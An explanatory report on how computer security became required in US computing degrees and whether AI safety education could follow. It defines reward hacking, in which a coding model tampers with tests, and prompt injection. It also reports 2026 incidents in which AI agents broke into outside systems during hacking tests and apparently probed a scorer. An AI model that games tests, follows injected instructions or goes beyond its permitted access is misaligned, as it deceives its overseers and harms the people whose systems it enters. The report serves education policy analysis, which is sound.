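# How security became required in computing degrees, and whether AI safety could follow

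## How a subject becomes required in a computing degree

Computer security is the protection of computers, networks and data against attack and misuse. In the 1990s American universities treated it as an elective specialty. Today every computing degree accredited by ABET must cover it. ABET checks individual engineering and computing degrees against published standards, and it also accredits whole degrees in cybersecurity. Its criteria for 2026–27 do not name AI safety, the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Security is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to change that, and following it starts with knowing who can set requirements for computing students.

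### Who decides

In the United States, departments, not federal agencies, set the content of computing degrees, subject to their university's approval. The Rochester Institute of Technology in New York (RIT, 2026), for example, announced a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence that includes AI security among its core courses, covers AI ethics in a first-year course, and offers AI policy and law as electives. The dean attributed the design to industry's needs and the college's expertise.

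Departments seldom design a degree from scratch, though. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published the first model curriculum in 1968. A model curriculum recommends what a degree should contain, and departments may adopt, adapt or ignore it. The IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) has worked on these documents with ACM since the 1991 edition, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined them for the latest computer science volume, according to ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024). Information systems, information technology, software engineering and computer engineering have their own volumes.

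The societies revise the computer science volume about once a decade. For CS2023, the current edition, a steering committee of 17 and a committee for each subject block worked from 2021 to early 2024. ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024) describes surveys of educators and employers, three public drafts, and a final round in which 182 educators judged which topics every graduate must know. In *CS2023*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Elizabeth Hawthorne and Alison Derbenwick Miller, then co-chairs of ACM's Education Board, argued that generative AI calls for more frequent updates and announced a task force on a "Living Curriculum". Unless that task force changes the schedule, the next chance to add a subject left out of CS2023 will come in about 2033.

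ABET can impose real sanctions, but only on programs that seek its accreditation. According to ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027*, it accredits individual degree programs, not departments or universities, and reviews a program only when the university asks in writing. Its criteria are minimum standards, and a program is either accredited or not. CSAB's *About Computing Accreditation* describes the process as voluntary and counts more than 600 accredited computing programs in the United States and 25 other countries. Federal student aid depends on the separate accreditation of the whole university, so a computing department can go without ABET accreditation and its students keep their aid.

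Three bodies share the work of accrediting computing degrees. ACM and IEEE-CS founded CSAB in the mid-1980s as an independent accreditor. CSAB now drafts the criteria for most kinds of computing degree and trains the volunteers who visit colleges. The Computing Accreditation Commission (CAC), part of ABET, took over CSAB's accrediting role in 2001. It reviews programs and votes on proposed criteria. The Computing Area Delegation (CAD), whose members represent the societies, opens each proposal to public comment for at least 180 days and then makes the final decision.

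ABET's *Governance* assigns approval of the criteria that bind every program to a larger Board of Delegates, but the policy manual also allows an area delegation to approve them. CSAB reported that CAD approved two such changes for computing in October 2025.

Some of the same people serve on several of these bodies. Paul Leidig, CSAB's president in 2025–26, also chairs CAD, a post without a vote. Rajendra Raj co-chaired CS2023 for IEEE-CS and sits on CSAB's board. Hawthorne serves on CSAB's criteria committee. Someone proposing a new subject therefore first has to convince perhaps a few dozen people, rather than several hundred departments. Those people are volunteers with many other subjects to consider.

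Government influences computing degrees indirectly, as a funder and an employer. It can pay for course materials, scholarships and curriculum committees, and it can choose which graduates to hire. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much university research and teaching, partly supported the work that Kumar and Raj summarised for other educators in *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)*. The National Security Agency (NSA) went further for security by creating the Centers of Academic Excellence designation for colleges that teach it to a set standard. Colleges that decline the money or the designation have no obligation to the government.

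### Four meanings of "required"

A subject may be "required" in computing degrees in any of four senses, which differ considerably in who must comply and how much teaching results.

The mildest form of requirement is a place among the core hours of a model curriculum. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines a core topic as one that "every computer science graduate must know" and counts the classroom hours needed to teach it. CS2023 divides computer science into 17 large subject blocks, called knowledge areas, and asks for 270 core hours across them, or a little under seven courses at about 40 hours each. Security has 6 of those hours and artificial intelligence 12. The requirement has almost no force, because the societies that publish the curriculum do not inspect anyone. A department can skip the six hours on security without consequence unless it also wants accreditation.

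Program criteria are ABET's extra requirements for degrees with particular words in their names. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* requires a degree with "cybersecurity", "information assurance" or a similar term in its name to include at least 45 semester credit hours of computing and cybersecurity, covering eight areas, from the protection of data to the effects of security on society. Computer science degrees do not have to meet these cybersecurity criteria.

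A degree's title determines which program criteria ABET applies, even where the teaching overlaps with another field. Liwa University in the United Arab Emirates offers an information technology degree with a concentration in artificial intelligence, and Gulf News' *A new academic achievement for Liwa University* reports that ABET accredited it under the program criteria for information technology. Criteria for AI degrees, once in force, would probably not apply to such a program as long as it kept its name. Under ABET's policy manual, a university may submit a specialization for review as a separate program, but it does not have to.

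General criteria apply to every program that the commission accredits, whatever its title, but they require little security content. For bachelor's degrees, "principles and practices of security and privacy in computing" is one of four items that a program must cover somewhere within at least 30 credit hours of computing. ABET doesn't specify a number of hours or a course for the item, so a department may satisfy its reviewers with a few weeks inside a course on networks or operating systems. A program that leaves the subject out puts its accreditation at risk, which matters to a department that advertises the status.

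The last meaning, a course that a department makes its majors pass, is the one a student would recognise. No requirement is more binding for students, since they cannot graduate without passing. But it does not apply at other universities, and the faculty who vote a course in can vote it out again. All the other kinds of requirement matter only so far as they lead departments to teach something, in a full course or part of one.

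None of the four automatically leads to the others. CS2023 gave artificial intelligence twelve core hours, and CSAB considered new program criteria that would have required "substantial coverage" of AI in accredited computer science degrees. After reading the public comments, CSAB's board voted on 1 February 2025 not to advance the proposal. Conversely, a department can require a course in AI safety next year without permission from ACM or ABET. That is by far the quickest way to get the subject taught somewhere, but it doesn't reach students in other departments.

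### Security's steps, in order

The table lists the main steps from the first federal training rules to the current model curriculum.

| Date | Step | What kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1988 | The Computer Security Act of 1987 becomes law; federal agencies must train staff who work with sensitive computer systems | A rule for government staff, not for colleges |
| 1999 | The NSA designates the first Centers of Academic Excellence | A voluntary designation for colleges |
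| December 2013 | ACM and IEEE-CS publish CS2013, with security as a knowledge area | Core hours |
| 31 December 2017 | Computing societies publish CSEC2017, the first joint guidelines for whole degrees in cybersecurity | Recommended content |
| 2018 | ABET approves criteria for cybersecurity degrees | Program criteria |
| 2019–20 review cycle | ABET reviews all computing programs for coverage of secure computing | General criteria |
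| January–February 2024 | ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI endorse CS2023, which keeps security as a knowledge area | Core hours |

### AI safety, AI security and responsible AI

Three phrases circulate in curricula and criteria for the harms that AI may do, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

AI safety covers serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. A typical topic is reward hacking. For example, developers reward a coding model whenever a program passes its tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests instead of repairing the program. This happens because the developers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. No attacker is involved, and the developers may have broken no rule of professional ethics.

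AI security is the protection of AI systems against attackers. The standard example of an attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the page for a user. The field is part of computer security, and it overlaps with AI safety because a hijacked system can do the same damage as a misaligned one.

Responsible AI is the loosest of these terms. It means building or using AI ethically, fairly and carefully. A course under that name might ask students to check whether a lending model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another. Teachers are divided over whether the term includes AI safety.

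The looseness matters because ABET's proposed program criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning list "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. CSAB expects CAD to take the final vote on 6 November 2026, and the criteria, if approved, would take effect in the fall of 2027. A department could meet that item with lectures on fairness, privacy and the law, and a reviewer could not fault it for leaving out reward hacking.

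A proposal with wider reach is vaguer still. In July 2026 CAC approved for comment a change to the general criteria that would add, in CSAB's words, "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the computing topics. Final action is due in the fall of 2027. "Use" could mean almost anything a student does with a chatbot. ABET has explained its own commitment to responsible use in terms of ethical principles, bias mitigation and the protection of academic integrity, but it was writing about running universities and accreditation reviews, so this only hints at what students would have to learn. A session on when to disclose help from a chatbot might well satisfy the requirement.

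AI security has a stronger claim to a required place, because the general criteria already require security and privacy in computing. A teacher can add prompt injection to an existing security course and count it toward that requirement, but could not count reward hacking without stretching the word "security" a long way. Training in AI security does not by itself lead to alignment either. CompTIA (2026), a company that sells professional certificates, lists the skills behind its SecAI+ certificate as securing AI systems, identifying threats that AI enables, managing AI risk, supporting AI governance and using AI tools for defence. The list is not an authority on the field, but it is probably a fair sample of the AI security training employers buy, and it does not include systems whose own aims go wrong.

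Conversely, if a criterion named only AI safety, a department could teach reward hacking and dangerous capabilities and never mention the lending model. People who want all of these subjects taught will have to get each one named, or get a definition that covers them written into the criteria. CSAB has shown that it will add definitions, since its July 2026 package includes a new one for "professional responsibilities".

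### What one precedent can establish

Security's history shows that a subject can move from an elective to the general criteria, and the route and committees it went through still exist. The move took a little over thirty years from the Computer Security Act, but only about six from the first security knowledge area in the model curriculum. An advocate for AI safety could reasonably plan around either figure, depending on how much of the earlier work (finding sponsors and teachers, and agreeing on content) is already done.

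It is harder to explain why security became required. Federal money, unfilled jobs, notorious break-ins and an organised body of teachers all put pressure on the same committees in the same years, and nobody can separate their effects by looking at security alone. Comparison with parallel and distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many processors at once, suggests some caution about the most popular explanation, government sponsorship. That subject received 15 core hours in CS2013 against security's 9, and ABET names it in the program criteria for computer science. It had a curriculum initiative backed by the National Science Foundation, but nothing like the NSA's designation of colleges. Evidently a subject could gain core hours without sponsorship on the scale that security received. That sponsorship may, however, explain why security, unlike parallel computing, also entered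 the criteria for every computing degree.

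## Finding a government sponsor

The NSA began designating colleges in 1999, and the federal government began paying security students in 2001, both well before the 2013 model curriculum made security a knowledge area. Federal agencies could not find enough people to protect their own computers, so they turned to universities for recruits, without setting out to change computing degrees.

### Training the government's own staff

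Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made every federal agency give regular, compulsory security training to all employees who managed, used or operated its computer systems. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later that year, had to write guidelines for the training, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel department, had to issue a regulation requiring it. NIST (1989) published its guidelines in November 1989. OPM's rule, *Training Requirement for the Computer Security Act*, took effect on 3 January 1992, four years after the Act. Each agency still decided which employees to train. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, checked compliance by sending a questionnaire to 85 agencies but did not verify the answers, so nobody can be sure how much training took place in the early years.

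The Act did nothing for colleges. They got a usable tool from the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, an interagency body that set security policy for the government's most sensitive systems. In June 1994 it issued a national training standard for security professionals in general, and it later added standards for particular jobs such as system administrator. Each was essentially a list of what a person in the job should know or be able to do. The committee intended the standards for military and intelligence staff, but colleges could easily compare them with their syllabuses, and by the end of the decade the NSA was using the standards to judge universities.

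### The shortage in numbers

In 1997, Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist who ran a security laboratory at Purdue University, gave Congress figures on the supply of security specialists. His *One View of A Critical National Need* reported that universities in the United States and Canada had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computer science and engineering over five years. The four American universities with dedicated security centers (George Mason, the University of California at Davis, Purdue, and Wisconsin-Milwaukee) had together produced 16 doctorates in security. Eight of the 16 graduates were US nationals, and only three went on to academic careers.

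As Spafford acknowledged, other universities also trained some specialists, so 16 is an undercount. Even so, three new academics in five years could not staff security courses across the country's computing departments. Companies were offering new security PhDs almost $100,000, compared with about $67,900 for an assistant professor working all year.

Spafford's main complaint was that professors could compete for research grants, but no federal program paid for the staff and equipment that keep a center running between projects. He asked for scholarships or forgivable loans for graduate students, awards to draw new PhDs into teaching, and long-term support for the existing centers. He estimated the cost at $20 million to $25 million a year and thought that a hundred more trained people each year would make a substantial difference.

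The supply of security doctorates grew slowly. Computerworld's *Security experts* reported that when Spafford later surveyed 23 leading universities, he still counted only 20. By the time of InternetNews' *Experts See Shortfall in Cybersecurity Research*, he estimated that all universities awarded 50 to 60 a year.

### A designation for colleges

On 11 May 1999 the NSA named the first seven Centers of Academic Excellence (NSA, 1999). They were James Madison, George Mason, Idaho State, Iowa State and Purdue universities, the University of California at Davis and the University of Idaho. Three of Spafford's four centers were on the list. The NSA had reviewed each university's application against published criteria based on the committee's training standards.

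In its announcement, the NSA offered a title but promised no money, and suggested that the centers might become focal points for recruiting. The title lasted three academic years, and then a college had to reapply. In March 2002 the NSA added a new group to the 23 universities already on its list, according to NSA (2002), and all of the original seven renewed.

CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History* traces the program to a shortage of staff in the intelligence agencies. The NSA later widened the program's purpose to the whole workforce, and the Department of Homeland Security became a co-sponsor in 2004. The NSA counted 312 designated colleges by the program's twentieth year, and the number has since passed 495.

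Today a college has to open its teaching to inspection. NSA's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process for Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024), a draft for the newest version of the designation, follows the same process as the older ones. The college submits a particular degree, minor or certificate and shows which of its courses cover each required topic. All students in the program must take those courses, since electives do not count. The college also sends:

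- syllabi from the past three years, and instructions for laboratory exercises;
- at least three student transcripts and six samples of student work, with names removed;
- the résumés of the teachers, and a plan for improving the program.

Reviewers from other designated colleges, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assess the application. A full-time faculty member has to take responsibility for it.

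In return, the college may advertise the program as validated and certify its graduates accordingly, and it is better placed to compete for federal grants. These rewards are modest for the amount of paperwork, but the growth from seven colleges to nearly five hundred suggests that departments valued them. The designation reaches only students in the validated program, so a university can hold it while its computer science majors graduate without a security course. CISA later complained about this gap.

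### Scholarships that students repay in service

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service is the most expensive of the government's tools. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) traces it to Presidential Decision Directive 63, a policy on protecting critical infrastructure that President Clinton issued on 22 May 1998. A national plan followed in January 2000, and the first 31 students enrolled in fall 2001.

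NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. The scholarship covers tuition and a stipend for up to three years. The current stipend is $27,000 or $37,000, according to NSF's *FAQ*. Graduates must work in a security job, usually for the government, for at least as long as they held the scholarship. They have 18 months after graduation to start and five years to finish. Those who do not serve must repay the money, or under NSF's rules it becomes a federal student loan with interest from the date of the award.

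At least 70 percent of scholars are supposed to join the federal executive branch. Up to 10 percent may serve by teaching security at a participating college, the part of the design closest to Spafford's request for more professors. Agencies may hire scholars without the usual competition.

By October 2025 the program had enrolled 6,146 students and graduated 5,341, an average of a little over 220 a year. It operates at 106 institutions, and its budget was about $63 million in fiscal 2024 and $72 million in 2025. NSF reports that 95.3 percent of graduates found qualifying work. The NSA hired 846 of them, more than any other employer. Most of the recent graduates earned master's degrees and only about 3.5 percent earned doctorates, so the program has done much more to fill government posts than to supply professors.

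The program produces only a few hundred graduates a year, while American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing. It probably affected computing departments more through its conditions and its grants for teaching. A university that wants scholarship money has to document a strong security program, and the NSA's designation is one accepted form of evidence, so the scholarships and the designation each gave colleges a reason to pursue the other. NSF also paid for course materials and teacher training. It credits a mentoring scheme from one such project, at Whatcom Community College in Washington State, with a dramatic rise in the number of designated community colleges. The national center that Whatcom now hosts has offered training to 2,381 teachers.

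The scholarship depends on federal hiring, but from February 2025 agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew offers to scholars, according to emails that reporters saw for Defense One (2025). The 18-month deadline still applied, and CyberScoop reported that some students faced debts of hundreds of thousands of dollars. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars that fall and resumed in January 2026. OPM promised a mass deferment, and its spokesperson told MeriTalk that no scholar had yet gone into repayment. CISA then cancelled its summer internships for scholars in 2026, according to CyberMaterial, a trade site. The 95.3 percent placement rate covers everyone since 2001, so it is a poor measure of how students fared during the freeze.

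The Defense Department runs a separate cyber scholarship, and the same freeze affected its graduates. Senator Gillibrand's office published a letter putting the cost at over $100,000 per scholarship per year. The government gets nothing for that money if the graduate goes to a private company.

### A common list of jobs

The National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), which NIST leads, began in 2010. Its main contribution is the NICE Framework, a catalogue of security jobs and the knowledge and skills each one needs. The 2020 revision describes 52 of these "work roles". A college applying for the NSA's validation has to name the three roles that best fit its program, from either this catalogue or the Defense Department's version. The catalogue does not legally bind colleges, but department chairs, personnel officers and grant reviewers can use it to describe the same job in the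 same words, which made it easier to argue that a given course prepared students for work.

### Whether attacks drove the measures

It is tempting to explain all this by the famous break-ins of the period. The dates support that explanation only in part.

| Federal measure | Well-known incident close to it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Security Act, January 1988 | The Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, November 1988 | The measure |
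| Presidential Decision Directive 63, May 1998 | Break-ins at Defense Department networks by teenage hackers, February 1998 | The incident |
| National plan that preceded CyberCorps, January 2000 | Attacks that took Yahoo and other large websites offline, February 2000 | The measure |
| NICE, 2010 | Intrusions into Pentagon networks, 2007 and 2008 | The incidents |

The 1988 Act cannot have been a response to the worm. The IT Law Wiki, a secondary source, attributes it to overlapping responsibilities among agencies and growing concern about computerised information. The 1998 directive did follow a break-in by teenagers, but its origins go back to a commission on critical infrastructure that President Clinton set up in July 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The commission reported in October 1997, four months before the break-in. When the NSA announced its centers, it cited the directive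 and the growing demand for specialists, and named no attack.

The case that an incident led to the program is stronger for NICE. It grew out of a cybersecurity initiative that President Bush launched in January 2008, a few months after intruders forced the Pentagon to shut down part of the email system in the defense secretary's office. The attacks of February 2000 and 11 September 2001 may have helped CyberCorps get funding, but they cannot have inspired the program, because officials had already planned it. In most of these cases, officials had a proposal before the incident that people now remember.

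### What the same tools offer AI

The government has extended two of its security tools to AI, and both extensions are about AI security.

The NSA now validates two kinds of "CyberAI" program. SecureAI programs teach students to protect AI systems throughout their life cycle, and AICyber programs teach them to use AI to defend networks. Only colleges that already hold one of the NSA's older designations, in cyber defense or cyber operations, can apply. The required topics include AI governance, law and ethics, but none is called AI safety or alignment. In the first year the NSA approved programs at six institutions, according to the University of West Florida, one of the six. Old Dominion University in Virginia was the first to win approval for both kinds, Kelsey Kendall reported for the university.

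A section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which FindLaw reproduces, allowed NSF to create a separate scholarship program for AI students who would go on to work in the "AI mission" of a government body. The section calls for courses in "technology ethics" but does not mention safety. NSF instead added AI to its existing scholarship program, CyberCorps. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, NSF's 2026 call for proposals, renames the program CyberAICorps. Its AI subject is narrower than Congress had authorised, covering the use of AI to defend computers and networks and ways to make AI systems hard to attack.

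Under the new rules, a university chooses to train either security scholars or AI scholars. Security scholars take at least four security courses and two in AI. AI scholars take at least four AI courses and two in security, and the stated purpose of their training is to protect AI systems. The first awards went to 14 universities on 28 July 2026. Each is capped at $2.5 million, so they can total at most $35 million. All 14 project titles that NSF listed concern both AI and cybersecurity. Vanderbilt's "Secure and Trustworthy AI Research and Training Program" sounds closest to AI safety, although "trustworthy" might refer to robustness against attack.

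The new program has one opening for AI safety, its Innovation Track, which pays up to $500,000 for new courses, teaching materials or teacher training. NSF accepts proposals that cover only AI. Universities, community colleges and nonprofit bodies such as professional societies can apply. A group with a plan for an alignment course could apply before the next target date, 3 April 2027. Reviewers might not favour such a course, because NSF describes the need mainly in terms of attackers and defenders.

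Training standards for AI safety are less developed. The AI Training Act of 2022 resembles the 1988 law on a much smaller scale. It required the White House budget office to create a course for federal purchasing staff on the benefits and risks of AI. The NICE Framework includes AI security as an area of competence, but no federal body appears to have written an equivalent of the 1994 standard that lists what an AI safety specialist should know.

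The closest thing AI safety has to a federal employer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. CyberAICorps scholars could presumably complete their required service there, since AI work counts as well as security work. But no scholarship or designation exists to supply the center with staff, whereas the NSA's academic centers were meant to supply the intelligence agencies.

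The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would add to the list. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 27 April, and it went to seven committees. The draft's contents include a section on the NIST center, AI scholarships and fellowships, and centers of AI excellence at community colleges.

### The summer of 2026

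In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites.

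These incidents fall under AI safety as well as AI security. The victims needed better defences, but no outside attacker was directing the agents at Hugging Face, and the agents' apparent interest in the scorer resembles reward hacking.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of its commitments involves university teaching. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Federal policy on AI education dates from before the incidents. Executive Order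 14277 of April 2025, which NSF cites as a reason for CyberAICorps, gives AI priority in scholarships for service because the government wants more people with AI skills.

Britain has a stronger public body for AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs researchers to test advanced models and funds outside work on alignment. Britain also has a counterpart to the NSA's designation. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, began certifying master's degrees in cybersecurity in 2014, but that program remains separate from the institute's work.

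### Whether a sponsor is forming

The main argument that a sponsor is forming is that existing programs have expanded easily to cover AI. NSF and the NSA each added AI within about four years of the 2022 Act, without creating a new institution. The officials who run these programs know how to review a syllabus and track a graduate, and for very little money they could add a topic on AI systems whose own aims go wrong. Congress has already authorised scholarships for AI work that need not concern security. The 2026 incidents have given federal agencies a direct interest, since AI agents probed some of the agencies' own sites. Sponsorship for security also took time, with the first seven centers coming eleven years after the 1988 Act.

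The case against is stronger at present. Security's sponsors already needed to hire people in the field. The NSA had posts to fill, and it went on to hire more CyberCorps graduates than any other employer. No federal agency has said it needs hundreds of AI safety graduates. Companies do the research and most of the hiring, and they can recruit without giving colleges an official designation. A scholarship for service can also turn into a loan if the graduate can't find a government job, as the hiring freeze of 2025 showed, so a student considering one in AI safety would have good reason to ask about the debt.

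Incidents alone are unlikely to change this. In the security cases, incidents mattered most when officials already had a proposal to advance, and no federal proposal on teaching AI safety was in circulation when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington now sponsors AI security education, and AI safety has at best a chance of being included under that heading. The easiest way to test that chance is to apply to the Innovation Track with a course on alignment, or to ask the NSA's working group to add alignment to its list of topics. After a refusal, advocates would know to look for their first money and their first employers outside the federal government.

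## Showing that there are jobs

Most colleges had no reason to train staff for the NSA. To persuade them that a security degree was worth offering, advocates had to show that ordinary employers were short of security staff too, so they cited published counts of unfilled jobs.

### A forecast of 3.5 million

The overview of the Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education's *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017* (2017), known as CSEC2017, opens with "an estimated shortfall of 3.5 million workers by the year 2021". The task force gave no source for this estimate. It argued that closing the gap would require curricular guidance, which CSEC2017 provided.

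Seven months before the date on the guidelines, Cybersecurity Ventures, a California research firm, forecast 3.5 million unfilled security jobs by 2021. The figure and the year both match, so the task force almost certainly took the number from there, directly or at second hand. The firm's editor, Steve Morgan (2017), described the forecast in *Cybersecurity Jobs Report 2017-2018* as a synthesis of dozens of figures from the media, job boards, vendors and governments. The global estimates he listed included Cisco's from 2014 (1 million), Symantec's (1.5 million by 2019) and one from ISACA, an association of auditors and security managers (2 million by 2019). None of them reached 3.5 million, and he did not show how he got from them to his own number. The report's sponsor, Herjavec Group, sells outsourced security services, so it gains when customers believe they cannot hire their own staff.

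A rival survey soon put the gap at only 1.8 million by 2022. Morgan (2017) replied in *Cybersecurity Jobs Report Vs Survey* that his firm did not conduct surveys and used a wider definition, which included cyberwarfare and the security of cars, aircraft and medical devices. The wider definition may explain some of the difference, but it weakens his firm's estimate as an argument for security degrees, because a carmaker looking for someone to secure its braking software might well prefer an automotive engineer.

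The figure of 3.5 million unfilled jobs stayed in use long after the forecast period. Morgan (2021) wrote in *Cybersecurity Jobs Report* that unfilled jobs had reached 3.5 million, as forecast, and predicted the same total for 2025. He called the rise from one million "350 percent", although it is 250 percent, and other writers repeated the mistake. In March 2022 Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, used the 3.5 million figure in a speech, and Bloomberg (2022) noted that she was apparently citing Cybersecurity Ventures.

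The CSEC2017 task force released its guidelines in February 2018 after nearly three years of work, so it had started about two years before Morgan published the forecast. The forecast therefore cannot be the reason CSEC2017 exists, but it gave department chairs a reason to adopt the guidelines.

### How the figures are made

ISC2, the association behind the 1.8 million figure, certifies security professionals and until recently published an annual "workforce gap". To calculate it, ISC2 (2024) takes the number of security staff that organisations would like to have over the next year, then subtracts the number they have now and the expected net inflow of people into the field. If a country's employers have 100 security staff and would like 130, and 15 people are about to enter the field while 5 leave, the gap is 30 minus 10, or 20. Employers may not have advertised or budgeted for any of those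 jobs. ISC2 also used its American estimate as the baseline for other countries, most of which lacked reliable data.

ISC2 last estimated the gap in 2024, at 4.8 million workers. ASIS, an association of security managers, reported that this was 19 percent more than a year earlier, while LinkedIn's figures showed new security postings declining in many countries, including the United States. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) gives no estimate. ISC2 explained that the people it surveys now consider missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. A third of them said that their organisations lacked the budget for adequate staffing, so part of the earlier gap was probably staff that employers wanted but could not afford.

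Another approach is to count job advertisements. CyberSeek, a joint project of CompTIA, the labor data company Lightcast and the federal NICE program, counts American cybersecurity job listings. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reported 514,359 for the year to April 2025, including technical jobs that are only partly about security. CyberSN, a staffing firm, removes duplicates and sorts listings by the work they describe. It counted 235,786 American postings from January to September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026). That was the lowest total for those months in its four years of data. It was 26.4 percent below 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4 percent below 2024.

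Researchers can also start from official statistics on occupations. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of NSF, commissioned the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) because no federal source measured the whole security workforce. The report estimated that workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000 people in the United States. The low figure covers only information security analysts, and the high one covers nine occupations whose members may do some security work.

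| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million, worldwide, forecast for 2021 and again for 2025 | A synthesis of other people's estimates | Morgan |
| 4.8 million, worldwide, 2024 | Staff that employers would like, less current staff and expected net inflow | ISC2 |
| 514,359, United States, year to April 2025 | All listings over twelve months, including partly related jobs | CompTIA |
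| 235,786, United States, January to September 2026 | Listings for security work, without duplicates | Help Net Security |
| 14,000 to 55,000, United States, early 2024 | Listings open on a job site at one time | NCSES |

The last row does not necessarily contradict the others. CyberSeek claimed 570,000 openings at about the same time, but it was counting a year's worth of listings, or about 47,500 a month. If each listing stayed open for a month, a search on any given day would find about that many, which is within the researchers' range. Only the smaller number measures how many jobs graduates could apply for in a given week. Even that number may be too high, because employers post one job on several sites or list a remote job in several cities.

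### Whether the shortage is real for graduates

Security professionals have been among the sharpest critics of these numbers. In *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, Schneier (2023) wrote that the 3.5 million figure had never made sense to him. He quoted Ben Rothke, another security specialist, who thinks employers have plenty of generalists and managers but too few people who can write code, understand technical architecture or hunt for intruders. Rothke added that "entry-level" security jobs often require two or three years of related work. In *The big lie of millions of information security jobs*, he argued that no verifiable count of such jobs exists.

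AFCEA's *Is the Cyber Workforce Shortage a Myth?* reports a talk by Klint Walker, an adviser at CISA, a federal agency that had promoted the idea of a shortage. Walker believed in the shortage until academics told him that colleges were turning out plenty of graduates. He blamed low pay, unattractive locations and employers who expect beginners to have ten years' experience. Richard Forno, who directs a graduate security program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told the same magazine that there was no overall shortage, though particular specialties might have one. In a passage reprinted by the security company ReversingLabs, Lesley Carhart, an industrial security specialist, accused universities and boot camps of selling students on an entry-level shortage that barely exists.

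The data mostly support the critics about jobs for beginners. A research group founded by Cisco found that only 0.7 percent of security postings in the G7 countries had a junior title, while 6.7 percent had a senior one (Help Net Security, *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, 2026). Most postings have neither label, so 0.7 percent understates the share open to new graduates. Still, senior postings grew 65 percent in the six months to March 2026, while junior postings grew 5.9 percent.

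American colleges awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022, 271 percent more than ten years earlier, according to NCSES. At that rate, they would produce 250,000 awards over the following decade. Federal forecasters expected the number of information security analysts to grow by only 53,000 between 2022 and 2032. This comparison somewhat understates the demand for graduates, since analysts who retire need replacing and other occupations hire security graduates too. But it does not suggest that the country needs many more programs.

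Defenders have two replies. Clar Rosso, then the head of ISC2, told Fortune that the true gap was larger than her organisation's estimate, because many organisations employ no security staff and do not realise that they should. She may be right about what they need, but graduates cannot get jobs at organisations that are not hiring. The other reply is that only 1 to 2 percent of security workers are unemployed, by the federal study's estimate. But that study counted people who had recently held jobs in the field, so it would miss a graduate who had never had one.

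### From a legal duty to a job

Laws and contracts give firmer evidence of demand than forecasts do, because they give employers a reason to pay for security work whether or not they see a need for it. Four American rules affected large numbers of employers:

- The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires each federal agency to appoint a senior officer whose main duty is information security.
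- The Security Rule under HIPAA, a health insurance and privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and most other holders of medical records.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes public companies assess the controls over their financial reporting. Companies keep their accounts on computers, so they need someone to check who can alter the records.
- The payment card standard is a contract, not a law. Card companies impose it on businesses that take their cards, and it requires regular security testing.

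The health rule shows how a legal duty turns into a job. Since 2005 it has required most hospitals to name one official responsible for security. The official need not work on security full time or hold a degree, and a dentist with two employees can name herself. But the rule also requires a written risk analysis, regular review of records of who has used the systems, training for all staff, and a plan for emergencies. A hospital with thousands of employees cannot leave all that to one person with another job, so it hires an analyst to review the records and perhaps a contractor to do the risk analysis. If patient data leak, the hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services, whose investigators can ask for the risk analysis and seek a penalty if there isn't one, so managers have a reason to pay for the work every year.

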